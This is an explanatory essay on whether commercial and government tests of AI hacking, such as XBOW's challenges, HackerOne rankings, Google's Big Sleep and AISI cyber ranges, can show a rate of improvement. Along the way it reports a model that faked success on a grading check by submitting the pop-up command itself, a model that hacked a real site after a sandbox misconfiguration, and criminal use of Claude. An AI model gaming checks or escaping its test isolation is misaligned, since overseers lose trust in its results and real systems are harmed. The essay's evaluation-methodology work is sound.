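# Can commercial tests of AI hacking show a trend? Single demonstrations and repeated measurement

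## What does a test of AI hacking measure, and who runs such tests?

Tests of AI hacking measure how well an AI system can break into computers. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text and code, and they can operate a computer when other software carries out the commands they write. A tester gives the model a target with a weakness and records whether the model gets in. One tester is the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how its tests progressed from chat-based questioning in 2023 to simulated attacks on whole networks. Security companies, AI developers and research groups also publish results, as a percentage of tasks solved, a count of flaws found or a place in a ranking.

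Policymakers and corporate security teams want these results to judge what a model can do and whether it is safe to release. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes both groups as running short of tests that still work. To predict when models will reach a dangerous level of skill, forecasters also need to know how fast models are improving. People disagree about whether the published results can show that rate of improvement, and much of the disagreement stems from how the tests work.

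### One task from start to finish

Suppose a small online shop displays pictures of its goods. Each picture's web address ends in a file name, and the server sends back whatever file the address names. The programmer forgot to make the server check that the file is in the picture folder, so a visitor can replace the file name with a path that leads out of the folder and read files the shop never meant to show. Security specialists call this common flaw path traversal. Before the test begins, the tester puts a text file on the server, outside the picture folder, containing a long random string called the "flag".

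The model produces only text, so it needs software called a scaffold (some sources say harness) to act on the server. The scaffold passes the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and keeps a record of what has happened so far. Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers, starts each challenge by giving the model a goal, details of the environment and instructions for tools such as a command line. In the shop example, a competent model would fetch the home page, notice the file names in the picture addresses, request a file that does not exist to see what error comes back, and then try to move up through the server's folders.

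Each round uses tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The tester sets a token budget, a limit on how many tokens the model may read or write in one attempt. Some testers instead limit the number of rounds, the time or the money spent. The run ends when the model finds the flag or reaches the limit.

Irregular counts a run as a success if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's own text, so no expert has to judge the attempt. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) uses a medical example to explain the statistical reason for such a check. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is 99% accurate, a positive result still means only about a 1% chance of illness, because false alarms among the healthy far outnumber the true cases. Vulnerabilities are also rare, and a model that judges its own findings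 raises many false alarms. XBOW, the security-testing company where Dolan-Gavitt works, has the model supply evidence, which ordinary code then checks.

Even a check written in ordinary code can accept a false result. One of XBOW's checks relied on a pop-up message, which is much easier to fake than a random string. The check opened whatever web address the model submitted and treated a pop-up as proof that the model had made a site run a malicious script. The model submitted an address that consisted of the pop-up command itself, with no site involved.

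The target also has to be isolated from real systems, and that isolation can fail. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that a misconfigured test environment at Irregular had left models connected to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

### Flags, ranges and source code

The shop is a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Human hackers compete in these challenges, which vary enormously in difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest and solved nothing in a professional one. A claim that a model solves capture-the-flag challenges is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies which ones.

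Most such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion requires many in sequence. Testers therefore build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model can safely attempt an attack of many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. A range measures progress more finely than a single flag, because testers can count the steps a model completes before it gets stuck. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute moved away from public flag challenges because they lacked realism, had limited complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The ranges have not fully solved the last problem, as AISI acknowledges that those it used to test Mythos Preview had no active defenders and no penalty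 for setting off alarms.

Testers can also point a model at software that people actually use. Success there is impressive, but testers can't tell what share of the flaws the model found. If a tester plants ten flaws in a program and the model finds seven, its miss rate (the share of known vulnerabilities that it fails to find) is 30%. If the model finds seven flaws in a real web browser, the tester can't calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the browser contains.

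Results also depend on how much the model knows at the start. In black-box testing, the model doesn't have the target's source code. XBOW's *Inside the Rise of Autonomous AI Hackers* describes agents that start with little more than a web address. In white-box testing, the model can read the code, so in the invented shop it could look for the line where the check ought to be. Dolan-Gavitt found that agents are better at finding vulnerabilities when they have the source code, and XBOW provided it when it ran its system on publicly available software. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that results from models analysing source code do not reliably transfer to settings where attackers cannot see it.

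### How hard the tester tried

A model that fails a task may lack the skill, or the tester may have given it bad instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show its full ability through prompts, tools, scaffold, repeated attempts and computing budget. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the purpose of elicitation as avoiding underestimates of what models can do. Such underestimates seem to happen, as Bengio and colleagues cite reports of outside parties who used better scaffolds to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

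A larger token budget alone can raise a model's score substantially. AISI and Irregular each ran a selection of their private tasks with much higher token limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, the two organisations describe a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An average attempt with the larger budget cost only around $10, but a proper evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

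Giving a model as much compute as possible suits testers who want to know the most it could do. To compare this year's model with last year's, testers have reason to keep the conditions the same, even if neither model performs at its best under them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* does this with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do.

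### Snapshots and trajectories

Suppose one company reports in March that Model A solved 60% of Test 1, and another reports in September that Model B solved 45% of Test 2. Each result is a snapshot of one system at one date under one set of conditions, with no comparable result before or after it, so the lower score in September doesn't show that AI got worse at hacking. Running both models on both tests, with the same scaffold and the same budget, would allow a direct comparison.

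| | Test 1 (easier) | Test 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (March) | 60% | 10% |
| Model B (September) | 90% | 45% |

The later model scores higher on both tests, by 30 points on one and 35 on the other, so the apparent decline came entirely from the change of test. If the September company had used an easier test, or allowed ten times as many tokens, comparing the two results would have exaggerated the improvement instead.

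A trajectory is a series of results for successive models, comparable enough to show a rate of change. Two models are a thin basis for one, and a tester who wants more points has to keep the tasks unchanged and give them to each new model as it appears. That is a fixed task set. It has a limited life, because Model B has already solved 90% of Test 1 and its successors have little room left in which to differ. When models solve nearly everything and the test no longer tells them apart, it has reached saturation. (One firm uses the vocabulary differently. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a "snapshot" means a dated version of the test itself, with its targets and rules.)

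### Four kinds of tester

Companies that sell security testing publish results to persuade buyers. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, wrote as a buyer, a security chief who was tired of inflated claims and wanted vendors to show him numbers. XBOW commissioned 104 web-hacking challenges from outside firms and used them for its first comparison of its system with human testers. It also released the challenges so that others could try new models on them. A seller wants to know whether its product, the model and scaffold together, beats the alternatives a customer might buy.

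Other companies test models for the AI developers. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* lists work on OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 family and on several generations of Anthropic's Claude. Gray Swan, a firm in Pittsburgh, runs adversarial tests on models before release, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). These tests examine the model itself, often with its safeguards off, so their scores reflect underlying ability, which can be well above what an ordinary customer could get the released product to do.

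Developers also run their own tests, and many have promised to act on the results. A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which a developer or government commits to act. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds that developers have published. OpenAI's "High" level covers, among other things, a model that can automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Its "Critical" level includes a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. Developers test a new model mostly to learn whether it has reached such a threshold. The thresholds are not easy to apply, and Jackson and colleagues complain that many are only weakly connected to evidence.

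Safety-motivated evaluators test models mainly to inform decisions about risk. AISI, a government body, says it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare. METR, a research non-profit, is best known for measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Lyptus Research, which Peters describes in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* as a not-for-profit AI safety group in Australia, extended METR's method to hacking. The speed of improvement matters to these evaluators because a government preparing for a capability needs to know roughly how long it has.

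The categories overlap. Irregular is a business that works for developers, but it ran the budget study jointly with AISI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that both the UK government and Anthropic use Irregular's SOLVE framework, which scores how hard a vulnerability is to find and exploit. OpenAI has had both AISI and Irregular test its models. Safety-motivated bodies do not necessarily run better tests.

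### The dispute

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) lists successes in AI hacking reported by the autumn of 2025. XBOW had topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies. Seven teams in a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. Google's Big Sleep system had found dozens more in open-source software, and a criminal had used Claude to automate an extortion campaign. Adkins, Evron and Schneier took these results as a sign that AI agents were getting better at every phase of an attack, faster than most people had expected.

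One side of the dispute holds that this kind of evidence is enough to establish a trend. The results came from organisations with different targets, software and motives, so it is hard to think of a single error that could have produced them all. Some of the results also involved real systems, which laboratory exercises don't fully reproduce. The evidence may also be exact enough for a company deciding whether to spend more on its defences.

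The other side argues that a list of successes shows the direction of change but not its speed. Companies choose what to announce and failures seldom make news, so the list would grow as more people tried the models, even if the models did not improve. On this view, a trend useful for forecasting or policy requires fixed tasks, a record of how the models' abilities were elicited, and thresholds that tie results to decisions. Proponents also claim that safety-motivated evaluators supplied these things and that the commercial demonstrations did not.

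Irregular, a commercial firm, argues that one-off discoveries cannot replace systematic measurement because they are hard to reproduce and hard to compare across models, so the disagreement over single demonstrations and repeated measurement does not simply divide companies from nonprofits. Fixed tasks have critics too. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that the field was still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. One can also accept that a trend needs repeated measurement and still doubt that only safety-motivated evaluators provided it.

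## What did security companies' demonstrations show?

On 5 August 2024, XBOW announced that its system had matched a top human professional at hacking web applications. Over the next two years, XBOW ran the system on live websites, Google reported previously unknown flaws that its AI had found in widely used software, and several tool builders claimed to have beaten XBOW's score on its own challenges.

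### Five professionals and 104 challenges

In 2024, XBOW compared its AI system with five penetration testers, professionals whom companies pay to attack their systems and report how they got in. They ranged from a junior tester to Federico Muttis, a principal tester with more than 20 years' experience. The testers had 40 hours to solve as many as they could of 104 web-hacking challenges that XBOW had commissioned. The system attempted the same challenges without human help. Muttis and the system each solved 85%, and the system took 28 minutes. The tester one grade below Muttis solved 59%, and the five testers together solved 87.5%.

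XBOW chose the field, the testers, the time limit and the scaffold, but outside firms wrote the challenges. According to Waisman, XBOW gave the firms a list of vulnerability types to cover and left the design to them. XBOW could still have favoured types that suited its system, but it couldn't tailor individual challenges. Because the challenges were new, the model could not have memorised the answers in training, and the human testers could not look them up.

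XBOW's comparison of times is weak. XBOW wrote that the humans "needed" 40 hours, but 40 hours was the time they had. That is about 23 minutes for each of the 104 challenges, so some of the human failures may be due to a lack of time. The system's 28 minutes come to about 16 seconds per challenge, barely enough to load a site and try a few attacks, so it almost certainly worked on many challenges at once. Working in parallel is an advantage for a customer in a hurry, but comparing effort would require the total machine time or the cost, and XBOW gave neither.

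Although Muttis and the system tied at 85% overall, Muttis came first on the hardest challenges, with the system second, while the system beat every human on the easy and medium ones. But *104 real pentests. Black-box. Benchmarked*, by Penetrify, which later used the same set, lists only eight hard challenges, alongside 45 easy and 51 medium. If XBOW graded them the same way in 2024, one more success on a hard challenge would have raised a score in that category by 12.5 percentage points, so the order of the top two there means little.

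Despite these reservations, the test is good evidence that by the summer of 2024 an AI system could solve most of a new set of fairly ordinary web challenges, and that only one of five professionals could match it. It is much less useful as the first point of a trend, because XBOW did not name the model, describe the scaffold or give the number of attempts per challenge. Someone who repeated the test a year later and scored higher could not have told whether a better model, better software around it or more attempts explained the improvement.

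The choice of challenges also mattered a great deal. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, estimated in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that a year before the interview, the best programs built on language models could solve only about 16% of the capture-the-flag challenges they faced. This is much lower than the 85% figure for roughly the same period. The two figures are compatible because the challenges and programs differed, but a trend starting at 16% would look very different from one starting at 85%.

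### First place on HackerOne

XBOW next tried its system on open-source software, with access to the source code. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, people then asked how it would do against live systems without that access. In response, the company entered bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, in which organisations invite outsiders to attack their systems and pay for valid reports. By June 2025 XBOW led the US ranking, and TechSpot put its score nearly 25% above that of its closest human rival. In August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

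HackerOne's *Reputation* explains the points system behind the ranking. A hacker earns 7 points for a report that the target's owner accepts as valid and none for one the owner marks as informative. If the owner rejects the report as not applicable, the hacker loses 5 points. If the owner pays a bounty, the hacker earns another 10 to 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with that owner's average. A payment at least one standard deviation above the average earns the full 50.

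A hacker can therefore score more points by finding many modest flaws than by finding a few severe ones. Ten modest flaws, each earning slightly less than the owner's average bounty, bring 10 × (7 + 15) = 220 points, while three severe flaws bring 3 × (7 + 50) = 171. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW's record resembled that of hackers who make a living from many small bugs. He put its score at around 17, apparently on the platform's 1-to-50 scale of impact, and said that tools of this sort excelled in volume but not yet in "business impact".

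XBOW published a breakdown of the reports behind its US ranking, which is more than most companies do.

| Outcome of XBOW's reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Owner fixed the flaw | 130 |
| Owner accepted the report, mostly without going on to fix the flaw | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Owners had accepted 433 of XBOW's nearly 1,060 reports, or about 41%. Duplicates are usually real flaws that someone else reported first, and including them raises the share to about 60%. XBOW wrote that owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue, but its own breakdown contradicts this.

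Assessments of how serious the flaws were differ. Amélie Koran, a security specialist who has worked for Walmart and the US government, described them to CyberScoop as "surface material". But owners had classed 54 of the previous 90 days' submissions as critical and 242 as high, together about a third of those with a rating. Koran and the owners could both be right, because severity measures the damage a flaw could do, and a flaw that is easy to find can do a lot of damage. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws such systems find vary widely in impact but are relatively easy to test for and to confirm with a program.

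XBOW's score also depended on its choice of targets. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of possible targets, far more than a start-up had the resources to attack, so XBOW built software to pick the promising ones. The software used signs such as login forms, protective filters and the number of reachable pages, and it grouped near-identical sites to avoid repeating work. XBOW's points could have risen because this software improved, or because newly opened programmes had many easy flaws, without the system getting any better at breaking into a given site.

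A hacker's rank also depends on the competition. Each leaderboard covers a selected period, and hackers appear in a country's ranking only if they opt in, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*. If a strong rival is inactive during that period, everyone below moves up a place. The blogger strayvoltage (2025) suspected in *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025* that many of XBOW's competitors were either low-skilled or using automation without investor funding. The blogger is a web tester who admits to a bias against AI and offers no data on the rivals, but the suspicion is reasonable. XBOW had a staff and venture funding, and de Moor told CyberScoop that the system cost more to run than it had earned in bounties.

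People took part at both the start and the end of the process, although XBOW described the system as needing no human input. Staff helped to work out what each programme allowed, using language models and manual curation. One programme expelled XBOW because it didn't permit automatic scanners. The security team reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. The policy was meant to keep out false reports. Prins, in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, reported a growing number of AI-written reports of flaws that seemed real but weren't. XBOW didn't say how many findings its reviewers held back, so the 41% acceptance rate measures the system and the reviewers together.

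On 5 August 2025, HackerOne announced separate rankings for individuals and for what it called AI-powered collectives. Prins said in HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* that the two groups operate in fundamentally different ways. Later that month, Waisman wrote that XBOW had answered its question and was no longer trying to climb the leaderboard.

*AI Penetration Testing Tool HACKBOX.AI Secures First Place in HackerOne's Q4 Rankings* (2026), a press release, claims that the Singaporean firm's product ranked first in the last quarter of 2025, shortly after it joined the platform. XBOW had stopped competing for rank by then, so even if the claim is accurate, it can't show that HACKBOX's product was better than XBOW's or that AI hacking had improved since the spring.

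XBOW showed that its system could find flaws in live systems, which no invented challenge could show. The owners of those systems, who had no reason to favor XBOW, accepted hundreds of its reports. Its finds included a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product that affected more than 2,000 machines. But XBOW didn't report how many sites the system had attacked without success, and its miss rate on live sites is unknown. Without those figures, we can't calculate a success rate, and we would need them from two dates to measure improvement.

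### Google's Big Sleep and the supply of bugs

Most of the flaws XBOW reported each affected a single organisation's website. Google aimed its system, Big Sleep, at software that other people build into their products. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed Big Sleep with Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities. In autumn 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) reported the first real-world vulnerability Big Sleep had found, in the database engine SQLite.

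The team gave the agent a lot of guidance. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They reasoned that where there is one bug, there are often related ones, so they gave the agent the description and text of a change and asked it to look for related problems that nobody had fixed. The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and started from a large change that turned out to be only loosely connected to the flaw.

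The flaw was in a function that expected a column number but in one situation could receive −1, a special value that stood for the row identifier. The function would then write to memory just outside the reserved space. An attacker could probably have exploited this. The agent's first test failed because it relied on an extension that wasn't installed. The agent searched the code for a substitute and eventually wrote a one-line database query that crashed the program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

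Project Zero then checked whether the flaw could have been found by fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program many automatically altered inputs until one makes it crash. A fuzzer ran for 150 hours of processor time without finding it. This doesn't show that Big Sleep was better than fuzzing in general. Existing fuzzing set-ups had missed the flaw partly because one left out the component that contained it and another used an older version of the code. The team thought that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

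So by late 2024 an AI agent with some human preparation could find an unknown and probably exploitable flaw in heavily tested software. Google later reported larger successes. In July, Joyce (2025) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Google had combined Big Sleep with intelligence on attackers' plans to identify a SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about. In August, iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* attributed the finds to a large-scale run of the system. Dataconomy (2025) quoted a Google spokesperson, Kimberly Samra, as saying that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and that a human expert was involved before the reports were sent.

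By 2026, Google had built a new agent scaffold around Gemini to search the code of its Chrome browser. Android Authority reported that two successive Chrome releases had fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases together. The counts of one flaw in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 1,072 in 2026 don't show a trend, because they measure different things. The first came from an experiment on one program and the second from a large run over several. The third covers all the security bugs that Google fixed in two versions of a browser, whoever or whatever found them.

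Google's effort had also grown. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported that a Chrome update fixed 433 flaws, 401 of them found by Google, while an equivalent update a year earlier fixed 11. Doug Turner, Chrome's director of engineering, credited advances in AI models and "a corresponding investment", but the count doesn't show how much each contributed.

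Even with constant effort, the number of flaws left to find would change from year to year. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and an AI system finds 40, which the developers fix. The next year, a better system could have found 60 of the original 100, including those 40, but it finds only 20 because the 40 have been fixed. If it is run instead on ten similar programs that nobody has searched, it finds 600. The same improvement in the system can therefore halve the count or multiply it by 15, depending on which programs it searches.

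A new technique can find bugs that older ones missed, so its first results can include mistakes that built up over many years. One of the Chrome flaws that Google found in 2026 had been in the code for more than 13 years. A surge of such finds could be followed by a decline as the backlog clears, even if the models keep improving. Something similar has already happened with fuzzing. Google Project Zero noted that a popular fuzzer had been quite effective at finding bugs in SQLite in 2015, but seemed to have reached a saturation point there after years of use. Programmers also add new flaws all the time, possibly at a changing rate.

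Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises research by Google's threat intelligence group, which warned that public data undercount the vulnerabilities found by AI. The standard catalogue of vulnerabilities has no agreed way to mark a flaw as found by AI, and providers of online services often fix flaws without requesting an entry. Of the flaws the group identified as likely found by AI, half allowed an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. The researchers attributed the seriousness of the AI-found flaws largely to research programmes sending their agents to audit sensitive parts of systems.

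### One public test, many scores

Invented challenges can be reused after somebody solves them. Waisman made XBOW's 104 challenges public on 9 November 2024. The files included a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets AI developers recognise test material and keep it out of their training data. The challenges seemed to be a fixed task set that anyone could use, with a score of 85% from 2024 as the starting point.

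Higher scores followed. *XBOW Analysis*, from the developers of the open-source hacking tool pwnkit, lists many of them, including 92.3% for a tool called KinoSec and 97.1% for another called BoxPwnr. The documentation for Shannon, a tool that reads an application's source code before attacking it, reports 96.15%. Penetrify claims 99% in its fastest mode and 100% in two slower ones. All these figures come from the tools' own builders, and the test conditions varied considerably.

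| Tool and score | Source code | Hints | Altered challenges | Attempts | Model | Excluded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW (2024), 85% | No, according to Shannon | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| KinoSec, 92.3% | No | Challenge descriptions | Unknown | Unknown | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None |
| Shannon, 96.15% | Yes | Clues removed from the code; descriptions supplied, according to pwnkit | Yes | Unknown | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | None |
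| BoxPwnr, 97.1% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Pooled over about ten set-ups | Several | None |
| Penetrify, 99% to 100% | No | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Shannon's developers say their score isn't comparable with XBOW's 85%. They gave their tool the source code, which makes most challenges easier. They also renamed revealing variables and files and deleted comments that explained the vulnerabilities, which makes the challenges harder for a tool that reads code. Nobody has measured how far one change offsets the other. The developers say they have published complete logs of every run, and they analyse their four failures in detail, but some of their arithmetic is careless. For example, they give 48 successes out of 51 medium challenges as 97.1% instead of 94.1%.

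Access to source code can determine whether a challenge is solvable. One of the 104 challenges depends on a login name and password that its author left in the source code. pwnkit's developers call it impossible without the code. They report that every model they tried without the code failed, while one with the code got in after about a dozen steps. Penetrify claims to have solved all 104 without the code. pwnkit's developers may be wrong, and a lucky guess at the password may be enough, or the challenge, public since 2024, may have been in the model's training data despite the canary string. Logs of the run would help explain the result, but Penetrify's account includes none and doesn't give the model's name or the number of attempts.

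The number of attempts can change a score as much as a new model can. If a tool has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 40% chance per attempt, five attempts give 92% and ten give more than 99%. pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) uses the same example but gives 92% for ten attempts, which understates the effect. The size of the boost depends on how many challenges the tool solves on some attempts but not others. It was large for BoxPwnr, whose 97.1% score counts a challenge as solved if any of about ten combinations of model and software solved it. The best single model scored 81.7%, below XBOW's 2024 result.

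The result of a single attempt can be due to chance. pwnkit's developers once solved a difficult challenge in eight steps and took this as a sign that a particular combination of features worked. The next day, the same combination failed on the same challenge with the same model.

Their most awkward finding was that many of the challenges would not build. On 7 April 2026 they downloaded XBOW's original files and tried to start all 104 challenges on a clean machine, and 39 of them (37.5%) failed. Each challenge runs a small website built from standard components, which it downloads from public archives when someone starts it. In 36 cases the download failed because the maintainers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had moved an old release to a different address. Another challenge needed a component with a known security hole, which the installation program had begun to refuse.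 Most of the repairs take one line of code.

In one run, pwnkit solved 45 challenges, which is 43.3% of all 104 or 69.2% of the 65 that would start. Its developers reported 87.5% on a repaired copy of the set, but that figure combined the successes of 74 runs with varying settings. Some of the rise from 69.2% must therefore come from the extra attempts, and the published totals don't show how much. The developers' explanation is incomplete because they presented the three percentages as the effect of using different versions of the test, with the same agent and model throughout.

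pwnkit's developers also reported that 19 challenges had yielded nothing in three different configurations, and concluded that these challenges were simply hard. But five of the 19 were there as a sanity check, and they failed too. On the same day, a separate run with the plainest settings solved four of the other 14. A fault in the three failed runs seems at least as likely as the difficulty of the challenges. The developers deserve some credit here, since outsiders can spot such problems only because they published so much detail.

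Anyone who reports a score out of 104 today must have repaired the broken challenges, used someone else's repaired copy, or counted the broken ones as failures. Other testers leave some challenges out. The 77.55% score that pwnkit lists for a tool called deadend-cli is based on about 98 challenges, and pwnkit's own later score of 97.9% is based on 95. Counting the nine missing challenges as failures would lower pwnkit's score to 89.4%.

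The scores suggest that by 2026 several AI tools could solve nearly all of a set of challenges on which XBOW and the best human tester had scored 85%. Better models probably account for some of that improvement, though access to source code, repeated attempts and exposure to the challenges during training may also have contributed. The set is also close to saturation, since Penetrify's fastest mode missed one challenge and its slower modes missed none. The company concedes that a score on this test "alone means little today", and advertises its speed and price instead.

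## Can separate demonstrations be joined into a trend?

Between 2024 and 2026, security companies reported higher scores and larger hauls of flaws. Over the same period they changed their models, their software, their spending and their targets. A forecaster who wants to know how fast the models are improving has to separate these causes, and a simple equation shows what that takes:

log performance = model + scaffold + budget − task difficulty + noise

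The model term is the AI model's own ability. The scaffold term is what the tester's software adds, and the budget term is what the tester's tokens, time or money add. Noise is luck, which can push a result either way. The equation uses logarithms because improvements in this field tend to multiply. If one unit is a doubling, a model that is twice as capable adds one unit, and so does a scaffold that lets the same model do twice as much.

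A test measures only performance, the left-hand side. The difference between an early result and a later one is the sum of the changes on the right. If the tester kept the scaffold, budget and tasks the same, those terms cancel, leaving the model's improvement plus some noise. If all of them changed, a rise of two units could mean that the model improved by two units, that the same model had a better scaffold, or that a far better model faced harder tasks.

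More demonstrations don't establish a trend if each has its own model, scaffold, budget and target. Each result depends on the unknown effects of all four, so even without noise, ten demonstrations give ten equations with forty unknowns, and an eleventh adds one equation and four more unknowns.

The differences between demonstrations would average out over hundreds of results if scaffolds, budgets and tasks varied at random around fixed levels. But builders keep improving their scaffolds, companies such as Google have spent more on the search, and testers move to harder targets once AI has beaten the old ones. The slope of a line through the results combines the effects of all these changes with progress in the models. Suppose that each year better models add one doubling, better scaffolds add half a doubling and bigger budgets add another half. On tasks of constant difficulty, the line would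 rise by two doublings a year, twice the models' true rate. If the tasks also became two doublings harder each year, the line would be flat, as if AI had stopped improving.

### What a larger budget is worth

Lyptus Research's study of hacking tasks indicates how large the budget term can be. The study measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million.

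The larger budget therefore multiplied a single model's time horizon by 10.5 ÷ 3.1 = 3.39, or 1.76 doublings. Lyptus estimated that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the same increase would take about ten months of progress (1.76 × 5.7).

Suppose one company tests the best model available in March with two million tokens, and another tests the best model available in September with ten million. At Lyptus's rate, six months of progress adds 1.05 doublings to the time horizon, and the larger budget adds another 1.76. Someone who didn't know the budgets would attribute all 2.81 doublings to six months of progress and calculate a doubling time of 2.1 months instead of 5.7. If the budgets were swapped, the time horizon would appear to fall by 39%.

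The ten-month figure may overstate the effect of the tokens alone. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a brief summary of the study, describes the larger budget as a re-run of the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model could gain successes but not lose any. A second attempt would probably have raised its score even without extra tokens, though the forecaster in the example would be misled either way.

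The right correction for a difference in token budgets varies between models and tests, so a forecaster may not be able to make it even when both budgets are known. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise that included Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional contests. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely improved the score of one model, labelled Model E, even though it ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. It may have been using its tokens unproductively.

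In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of code-breaking, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted every task with two hours and again with sixteen. The extra time raised its successes in the easier tier by 12%, from 42 to 47 out of 49, which left almost no room for further improvement. On the scaled-down tasks in the harder tier, it raised them by 38%, from 119 to 164.

Testers can measure the effects of the model and the token budget separately by running several models at several budgets on the same tasks. AISI did this on its cyber ranges with seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Readers can't separate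 these two effects using announcements in which each model appears once, at one budget that the company may not have disclosed.

### GPT-5 in two companies' tests

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the model did about as well as its predecessor o3 on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, and it couldn't complete any of OpenAI's cyber ranges without help. Later that month, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that the same model had more than doubled the performance of XBOW's agent.

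The size of the gain depends on the measure. On XBOW's internal tests, the success rate rose from 55% to 79%, so successes increased by 44% and failures fell by more than half. The median number of steps the agent needed to produce a working attack fell from 24 to 17. On live targets from HackerOne, the agent broke into nearly twice as many in the same time.

XBOW compared GPT-5 with a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models in the same agent scaffold. The doubling in performance is therefore a difference between models, and it doesn't show how much the scaffold added to GPT-5. To measure that, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same targets with and without the scaffold.

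OpenAI found no improvement over o3, while XBOW found a large improvement over a mixture that it had considered its best option. De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they "didn't get much joy out of o3". The two companies used different tasks and scaffolds, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, but the measured gain from one model to the next evidently depended on the test conditions. If so, the effects of model and scaffold don't simply add up, and a correction worked out for one model may be wrong for its successor. OpenAI itself had said that its results were likely lower bounds and that better scaffolding could raise them substantially.

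Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, held the model constant and changed the software around it. Their model had 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), small enough for the whole system to run on a consumer laptop. The target was a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine vulnerabilities. The full system combined several copies of the model with hand-written search patterns, hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors when a program crashes.

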